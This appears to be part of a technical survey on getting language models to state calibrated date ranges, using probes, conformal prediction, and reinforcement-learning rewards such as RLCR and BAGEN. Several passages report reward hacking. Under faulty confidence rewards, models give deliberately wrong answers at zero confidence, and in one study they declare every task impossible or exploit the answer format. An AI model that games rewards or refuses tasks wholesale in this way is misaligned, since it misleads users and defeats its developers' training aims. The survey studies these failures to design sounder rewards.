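Researchers can also train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict a model's answers from its internal activity before it writes anything. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) did this in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, using Llama-2-7B, a small, old open model, to continue sequences of numbers. Ranges meant to contain 90% of the model's answers contained about 91%. In a related test, a probe's single estimates were about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers and took less computation.

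The 91% refers to answers the model would give, whether or not they are true. If a model always gives the same wrong date, a perfect probe will predict a narrow range around that date. The probes also did worse on unfamiliar data. On real-world sequences, coverage at the 90% target was 88.5% for a probe trained on the same datasets, 82.1% for probes trained on other datasets, and 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial sequences.

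#### Why these methods don't replace bounds from documents

Suppose a model reads the article of 20 March and answers "When did she leave?" 100 times. If it says "20 March" 98 times, the middle 90% of its answers all fall on that day. But the article still allows any earlier day, and the answers agree because the model keeps making the same mistake.

Sampling can still help with documents if the developer repeats the full prompt and compares the limits. If nine runs give 3 March as the earliest date and one gives 20 March, somebody should check how the model read the sources in the run that gave 20 March.

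### Conformal prediction for a latest date

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to correct its new ranges. It works with any of the methods above, because it needs only the ranges and the true answers.

Suppose a model gives latest possible dates from memory, and a developer wants 90% of them to hold. The developer collects 19 past events whose dates are on record, asks the model for a latest date for each and counts how many days the true date fell after it. A negative number means that the event happened before the stated date. The invented results, in order, are

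−12, −9, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 15.

The model's dates held in 14 of the 19 cases, or 74%. For n past cases and a target of 1 − α, the method picks the value in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Here k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest value is 6. The developer therefore moves every new latest date six days later, so "on or before 10 May" becomes "on or before 16 May".

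If a new event is of the same kind as the 19 past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 18th smallest past error only if it lands in one of the last two places, which has a 2 in 20 chance. The corrected date therefore holds with a probability of at least 90%.

The correction can also be negative. If the 18th smallest value were −4, the model's dates would be looser than necessary, and the developer could move them four days earlier.

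#### How many past cases to use

A 90% target needs at least nine past cases and a 95% target needs at least 19, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Hobor and colleagues treated groups with fewer than 15 cases as too small, but by this formula 15 is also too few for their 95% target.

More cases also make the result more dependable. The 90% is an average over all the sets of past cases the developer might have collected. With a single set of 19 cases, the long-run share of new dates that hold would typically be between 77% and 98%. With 199 cases, it would be between about 86% and 93%.

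#### Correcting both ends of a range

For a range with two limits, Epstein and colleagues measure how far the truth falls outside the nearer limit, then move both limits outward by the same amount. In FermiEval, this brought coverage close to the target for all three models. The average interval score improved by 25% at the 90% target and by 59% at the 99% target, so the better coverage outweighed the extra width.

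A fixed number of days suits recent departures but not medieval battles. Hobor and colleagues deal with differences in scale by dividing each error by the width of the model's range. If q is the value picked from the sorted list, the corrected range is

estimate ± q × original width.

Coverage came close to 95% for most models and types of question, but the ranges became much wider. The value of q was typically between 2 and 5, which Hobor and colleagues describe as making the ranges two to five times wider. But the new range extends q times the original width on each side of the estimate, so it is four to ten times wider. A two-year range would become 8 to 20 years.

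The correction should not move bounds that come from reliable documents. The article of 20 March shows that the laboratory head had left by then, so moving the latest date to 26 March would only add impossible days. Widening can still improve a best estimate. If past errors suggest widening "17 to 20 March" by five days at each end, the result is 12 to 25 March, and the article's date limits that to 12 to 20 March.

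#### When recent events differ from past ones

The guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their errors is equally likely. If errors tend to be larger for new events than for past ones, the new event is more likely to rank in one of the last two places, and fewer than 90% of the corrected dates will hold. If all the errors in the example doubled, the six-day correction would cover only 16 of the 19 cases, or 84%.

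A width correction estimated from past cases is especially likely to be too small for recent events, because the model learned from fewer reports of them and its errors are likely to be larger. For an event after its training data ends, the model needs a document that reports the event. Past cases with well-documented dates may also involve better-known people than new cases do, as with samples used to estimate a reporting lag. Errors can also change when the model is updated, so a developer should collect new cases after each update.

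Even when the cases are exchangeable, the 90% is an average over all events. If three quarters of the questions are about well-known events, the dates could be correct for 98% of those and only 66% of the rest. A developer who cares about obscure events needs a separate set of past cases for them.

### Making claims less specific

Widening a range works for numbers, but many answers are sentences. Conformal Linguistic Calibration, a method from Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, makes a statement vaguer until it is reliable enough. It has four steps:

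1. Ask the model the same question many times and group answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the others in stages, closest first.
3. At each stage, have a language model write a claim that fits the answers included so far and excludes the rest.
4. Use past questions with known answers to decide how large a share of the answers a claim must include.

One of their examples is the question "When did Brexit happen?" The most common answer is 2020, and other answers are 2019 and 2016. The method adds 2019 first because it is closer to 2020, even if 2016 appears more often. The table shows how this could work with 20 invented answers, of which 11 are 2020, five are 2016 and four are 2019.

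| Years included | Share of answers | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55% | "in 2020" |
| 2019 and 2020 | 75% | "in 2019 or 2020" |
| 2016, 2019 and 2020 | 100% | "between 2016 and 2020" |

Suppose past questions show that a claim is reliable enough once it covers 70% of the model's answers to a question. If 2019 and 2020 together account for 70% of the answers, the model should say "in 2019 or 2020". The 70% is the share of answers that fit the claim, not the probability that the claim is true, because a model can repeat a false date in most of its answers. Only the past questions show how often that happens.

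Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that each wider range includes the previous one. A language model's claims don't always meet this condition, because a vaguer claim may leave out a year that the previous one allowed. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a related method, Learn-Then-Test, which checks each possible threshold separately against the past questions. It can guarantee, for example, with 95% confidence, that no more than 10% of the claims are wrong. Like conformal prediction, it assumes that new questions resemble the past ones.

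While designing the method, the researchers found that the language model writing the claims often ignored answers it recognised as false, so they had to present all the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. Standard measures of text similarity were also poor at judging distances in time, so the researchers asked a language model to pick the closest answers. For dates, a program can calculate the distance directly.

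The Brexit example also shows a limit of the method. The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left on 31 January 2020. Answers of "2016" may refer to the vote, in which case the model isn't unsure about the date. "Between 2016 and 2020" would then treat two events with known dates as one event with an uncertain date. Asking for "the day the United Kingdom left the European Union" would avoid the ambiguity.

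Jiang and colleagues used this approach to get a model with seven billion parameters to score higher on accuracy than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on a hard set of questions. They count a vaguer claim as correct, so part of the gain may come from the model being less specific.

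## Training models to report bounds

Training can make a model report bounds more often or almost never, depending on which answers it rewards. Prompting a model for a range, or widening that range afterward, doesn't change the model itself.

### A reward for naming one month

In *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small, three-billion-parameter model to date news events. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those with high scores. Each question contained the headline and abstract of a New York Times article, and the answer had to be one month, such as "2023-12". The prompt did not let the model decline: "Always provide your best inferred date, even if the information is ambiguous."

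The accuracy reward depends on m, the number of months between the answer and the recorded date. At its strict setting it is

e^(−0.1m).

The accuracy reward is 1 for the right month and decays exponentially with the error, at a rate of 0.1 per month. The month before or after earns 0.90, and a month one year away earns 0.30. For difficult articles, training began with a rate of 0.07, which reduced the penalty for large errors, and then became stricter. Correct formatting adds at most 0.1. An answer in any other format earns no accuracy reward, and a refusal such as "none" loses between 0.1 and 0.3.

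Suppose the evidence leaves 12 possible months, all equally likely.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Average accuracy reward | Average total, with the best formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sixth month | 8% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The last month | 8% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| The range of all 12 months | 100% | 0 | 0.05 |
| "None" | – | 0 | −0.25 to −0.05 |

A model that names the sixth month is wrong 11 times out of 12, but never by more than six months, so it still gets three quarters of the full accuracy reward. If it gives the range instead, it is certain to be right but gets almost no reward.

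Liu and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and compared each score with the average of the five. If four attempts named the sixth month and one gave the range, the average would be 0.69 and the range would score 0.64 below it. Training would then make ranges rarer, because it discourages answers that score below the average.

This reward is sensible for someone who wants one month, and unlike exact-match grading, it gives credit for near misses. It would even work for the laboratory head if the model had both the staff page and the article, because the whole range lies in March 2026. With only the article, the correct answer is "in or before March 2026", which the required format can't express.

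#### Results and recorded dates

The first stage of training raised Time-R1's average score on four tasks about dates from 0.24 to 0.65. DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 200 times larger, also scored 0.65, and DeepSeek-R1, which is as large as DeepSeek-V3 and reasons before answering, scored 0.69. In a second stage, Time-R1 learned to date articles from after its knowledge cutoff. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.75 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.60 for the small model before training.

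The second result is weaker than it looks. All the test articles came from August 2024 to February 2025. If each month had the same number of articles, a program that always answered "2024-11" would score 0.95. Even always answering "2024-07", the month before the test period, would score 0.78. The prompt did not reveal the period, but Time-R1 had trained on invented articles for those months. Liu and colleagues also kept the version of the model that did best on the test set, which tends to inflate the score.

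The prompt asks when the event occurred, but the recorded answers are publication dates, labeled "Event Pub Date" in the examples in the paper's appendix. One example is an article about reactions to the US presidential debate of 27 June 2024. The model answered June, but the recorded date was in July, so it lost about a tenth of the accuracy reward. Another article, from July 2018, describes how Russian spies paid for the hacking of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. A model that dated the hacking to July 2016 would be scored as 24 months off and earn 0.09 for the date.

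Daily newspapers report most events in the month they happen, so the event and its publication usually fall in the same month. When they don't, the model gets more reward for giving the publication date, which is the same mistake as answering "20 March" for the laboratory head.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also depend on how sure the model claims to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one,

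reward = c − (q − c)².

An answer given with full confidence scores 1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model therefore scores highest on average by choosing the most likely answer and stating its true probability. If there is a 50% chance that the laboratory head left on 20 March, "20 March, 50% confident" averages 0.25 and "20 March, 100% confident" averages 0. If all 18 days are equally likely, naming any one day with 100% confidence averages −0.89.

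Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. The gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

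| Training | Accuracy, same task | Gap, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Gap, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR nearly closed the gap on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other tests, ordinary training widened the gap, while RLCR roughly halved it. One of those tests was SimpleQA, in which about a third of the answers are dates, but the average doesn't show how the model did on those questions. In a separate mathematics experiment, RLCR cut the gap from 26 to 10 points.

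#### Why confidence in one date is not a range

The answer "20 March, 50% confident" doesn't show how the other 50% is spread across other dates. If newspapers report such departures quickly, nearly all of it falls on the few days before, and a reader could conclude that she probably left that week. If the article mentions an old departure in passing, the other 50% could be spread over the previous two years, and the reader couldn't draw that conclusion. RLCR rewards the same answer in both cases.

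If the reference answer is a single day, RLCR counts a range as wrong. The most reward a model can then get is zero, by stating zero confidence, which is slightly less than an honest guess at the day would earn on average.

If a range counts as right whenever it contains the true date, the widest ranges will always earn the full reward. The reward therefore needs to penalize width, as the interval score does.

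### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Some rewards for honest confidence encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. One such reward replaces RLCR's squared error with a logarithm, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q).

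For any given answer, the model still maximises this reward by reporting its actual confidence. But "20 March, 50% confident" now loses 0.19 on average, while "1 January 1800, 0% confident" loses nothing. If a date is less than about 65% likely to be right, the model scores higher on average by instead giving one that is certain to be wrong.

RLCR has the same weakness if a developer weights the confidence term too heavily. At three times the usual weight, an honest answer that is 50% likely scores −0.25 on average. Tan and colleagues prove that the weight must not exceed 1. When they trained models on mathematics and on questions about supplied texts, the models exploited the faulty rewards on some questions, while the sound rewards were harder to exploit.

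They also connect these rewards to the tests proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which penalise wrong answers according to a confidence threshold t. Adding up the results for every threshold, with weight 2(1 − t), gives

for a right answer: 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

for a wrong answer: −q².

This is the RLCR reward. Other weights penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, and the trained models tended towards whichever was penalized less. A developer who considers a falsely precise date worse than a vague one could choose weights that penalize overconfidence more.

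### Rewarding several answers at once

A list of possible dates with a probability for each can convey more information than a single date with a confidence level. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models for every plausible answer, with probabilities that add up to 1. The option "None of the above" covers whatever the model can't list. For the laboratory head, a model could give 50% to 20 March, 25% to 19 March, 12.5% to 18 March and 12.5% to "None of the above". A reader could then tell that she probably left between 18 and 20 March.

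The training followed RLCR but gave a reward of −1 to any list whose probabilities did not add up to 1. On open-ended questions, a four-billion-parameter model finished with a 9-point gap between confidence and accuracy, compared with 15 points when it listed two guesses and 25 when it gave a single answer. The longer lists narrowed the gap but did not improve the answers, since accuracy was 33 to 34% in all three cases.

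In a test without training, removing the last option, "None of the above", raised the same model's gap on open-ended questions from 33 to 50 points, because the model had to divide all the probability among the answers it could generate.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three different answers, each with a confidence. The model earned a point for each right answer and lost the average squared error of the three confidences. When it suggested diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, its lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained 0.65 and took more than twice as much text. However, the list model's first answer was less accurate, right 43% of the time instead of 55%.

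The method worked less well on questions with one right answer and missing evidence, which is the usual situation with dates. The right answer was among the model's three answers only 27% of the time, yet its confidences tended to add up to 100%, even after training. A model that does this with dates might give 18, 19 and 20 March a total of 100%, ruling out 15 other days that the documents allow.

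Both methods also treat dates as unrelated labels. If the laboratory head left on 19 March, they treat an answer of 20 March as just as wrong as an answer of 1950. Listing every possible day is manageable for 18 days but not for a range of several years.

### Rewards that take distance into account

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict numbers, where a close answer is better than a distant one. A common reward for this task is the negative squared error of each attempt. This reward pushes every attempt towards the same central value, so the spread of the attempts no longer shows how uncertain the prediction is.

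Their alternative scores all the attempts together. For K attempts p₁ to p_K and a true value y, the score is

−(average distance from an attempt to y) + ½ × (average distance between two attempts),

where the second average covers all K² pairs, including each attempt paired with itself. Each attempt then earns the difference between the score with it and the score without it.

Park and colleagues illustrate this with a true value of 5 and attempts of 3, 4 and 8. These numbers could also be days in March. The score for all three attempts is −0.89.

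| Attempt | Squared-error reward | Score without this attempt | Reward for its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | −4 | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 March | −1 | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 March | −9 | −1.25 | 0.36 |

8 March is the furthest from the true date, but it gets as much credit as 4 March because it is the only attempt that falls after the true date. 3 March adds little because 4 March is also too early but closer.

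For the laboratory head, the same score is also higher when the attempts reflect the uncertainty about the date. If all 18 days are equally likely, the average score is −4.5 when every attempt names 11 March, and about −3.0 when a large number of attempts are spread evenly over the 18 days.

Park and colleagues tested the method on the speed and memory use of computer programs and on the properties of molecules. It produced better-calibrated spreads and better average predictions than training on squared error. For program running time, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings rose from 0.60 to 0.66.

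The tests did not include dates, but a date is easy to convert into a number of days. The main drawback is that each answer is still a single number. Only someone who samples the model many times sees the spread, so a person who asks once would still read "11 March".

### A model trained to state both limits

The closest published test of training models to give ranges concerns computing budgets. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model partway through a task must give lower and upper limits on how much more text it will need to generate, or declare the task impossible. A model with seven billion parameters first learned to reproduce example answers through supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for good ranges.

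On a box-pushing puzzle, the model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both stages. With fine-tuning alone, the rate was between 26% and 53%, except when the training examples had very wide ranges. The result depended largely on how wide the ranges in those examples were, as the table shows for fine-tuning alone. The table uses the middle of each range as the model's estimate.

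| Width of the ranges in the examples | Ranges that contained the truth | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the remaining amount | 26% | 45% |
| 100 tokens | 47% | 49% |
| 1,000 tokens | over 90% | 170% |

The researchers had to choose these widths because nothing in the task determines how wide an honest range should be. Examples based on dated documents need no arbitrary width, because the documents determine the range. Here, the staff page and the article support 3 to 20 March.

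Reinforcement learning without the first stage failed completely. The model either declared every task impossible or wrote answers in an invalid format that exploited the reward. A model trained this way on dates might learn to answer "unknown" every time.

Lin and colleagues score a range by multiplying whether it contains the truth by how narrow it is. This would be a poor reward for dates. Suppose narrowness is measured as 1 − n/18 for a range of n days, and 18 days are equally likely. The best answer would then be a nine-day range, which is wrong half the time. The interval score avoids this by adding a penalty for width to a penalty for missing the truth.

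### A proposed recipe for dates

This section proposes a way to train a model to report bounds, based on the studies above. Nobody appears to have tested it on dates.

1. Choose events and documents as for the test of date bounds, so that the exact day is on record but hidden from the model.
2. Label each document with the earliest or latest possible date that it supports, and have a program combine these into a range.
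3. Fine-tune the model on answers with separate fields for the earliest date, the latest date, a best estimate and the source of each limit.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using an interval score as a penalty.

For the laboratory head, the hidden date might be 18 March. The model would receive the staff page and the article, and the target would be 3 to 20 March.

#### Examples with a stated date

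If every training example required a range, the model could learn to give one even when a document names the day. The training set therefore needs examples in which small changes to the documents change the correct answer.

| Documents | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff page of 3 March; article of Friday 20 March, "has left" | 3 March | 20 March |
| The same, but the article reads "left on Wednesday" | 18 March | 18 March |
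| Only the article, "has left" | blank | 20 March |
| Only the staff page | 3 March | blank |
| An article that does not mention her | blank | blank |

The first two rows differ by a few words, so a model must read them to get both right. In the second row, the interval score gives a penalty of 17 points for "3 to 20 March" and no penalty for "18 March", which discourages unnecessary hedging. Roughly half the examples could state the day, since annotators found a precise date for just over half of the one-day events in the news documents that Reimers and colleagues studied.

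#### Setting the reward

Scoring a range against the hidden date sometimes rewards luck. If the laboratory head left on 18 March, a model that guesses "18 March" scores 0 and beats the correct range, which scores 17. Such guesses do worse than the correct range over many events, but they make training less stable. Averaging the score over every day in the supported range avoids this. "18 March" then scores 137, and the correct range still scores 17.

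If every day in a range is equally likely, a 90% interval score rewards a model for cutting days off the range when it is longer than 20 days. With a 99% interval score, reporting the full range is still best for ranges of up to 200 days.

The reward needs to score the best estimate separately, at the 90% level and against the hidden date, so that the model can learn how quickly newspapers report departures. For open ranges, the reward should score only the limit that the documents support and check that the other field is blank.

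A cap on the penalty stops one wildly wrong answer from dominating a training step, but it has to be much larger than the width of the range. With a cap of 17 points, "3 to 20 March" would always receive a penalty of 17, while "20 March" would average 16.1 because it is right one time in 18, so training would favor the guess. Leaving a field blank when the documents supply a limit should receive the maximum penalty, or the model could avoid penalties by answering nothing.

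### What could go wrong

#### Wrong labels and wide ranges

The recipe depends on two kinds of label, and each can be wrong. The recorded date may be the day a contract ended, even if the person stopped work weeks earlier and the newspaper reported it then. Training on such dates would carry the error into the model's best estimate. If more than 5% of the recorded dates fall after the article's publication date, a 90% interval score rewards the model for extending its interval past that date.

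The computed range can be wrong too, for example if the staff page was out of date. A program can find many of these errors by checking whether the recorded date falls outside the range. The affected examples shouldn't all be deleted, because the model also has to learn when to distrust a page. An example can stay in the training set, with "on or before 20 March" as the correct answer, if the documents contain a clue to the error, such as another name on the page that was already out of date. Without a clue, the model can't learn anything useful from the example.

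People would have to label many real documents, and they disagree about dates fairly often. Invented documents avoid this because the program that writes them can record which bounds they support. But a model trained only on invented documents may do worse on real articles, so a mixture of real and invented documents is safer.

Even with correct labels, training can favor wider ranges when a model is uncertain how to read a sentence, because the penalty for missing a day is much larger than the penalty for including an extra one. Developers should therefore track both coverage and the number of unnecessary days during training.

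#### Dates the model remembers

A model can still remember a date that has been removed from the documents. If it recalls that a well-known chief executive left on 18 March, the best-estimate score rewards it for naming that day. The model may then learn to give precise estimates whatever the documents contain, even for people it knows nothing about.

Changing the names and moving all the dates in an example by the same amount makes a model's memory of the real events less useful. Moving the dates by a whole number of weeks keeps the days of the week correct, so "left on Wednesday" still works. References to holidays or elections would need separate changes. Events from after the model's training data ends avoid the problem, but there are fewer of them.

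#### Poor transfer to new events

A model may learn the training examples without learning a general method. When Lin and colleagues tested models on a task they had not been trained on, the models kept only 17 to 36% of their reward. Most of the answers still had the right format, but the ranges rarely contained the true value. A model trained on the dates of departures could likewise give correctly formatted ranges for battles or new laws but get the limits wrong.

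Cheng and Miyao found a similar problem with dates when they trained classifiers on a small collection of news articles published close together. The classifiers, which sort events as before or after the dates in a text, did well on test articles from the same collection. On 20 unrelated articles, they did worse than versions trained on more varied news. Adding 220 annotated articles improved results on the unrelated set.

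A training set built from old events will contain profiles and official records that were published later, and recent events don't have such documents yet. To prepare a model for recent news, developers can make a second version of each example that includes only documents available a day or two after the event. They should also test the model on events later than any in the training set, as Liu and colleagues did.

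Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. Damani and colleagues tried a version of RLCR that first trained the model on 500 example analyses of uncertainty. It had the best calibration in their mathematics experiment, but its accuracy on unrelated questions fell significantly. A developer who trains a model on date ranges should check that it can still answer questions that don't involve dates.
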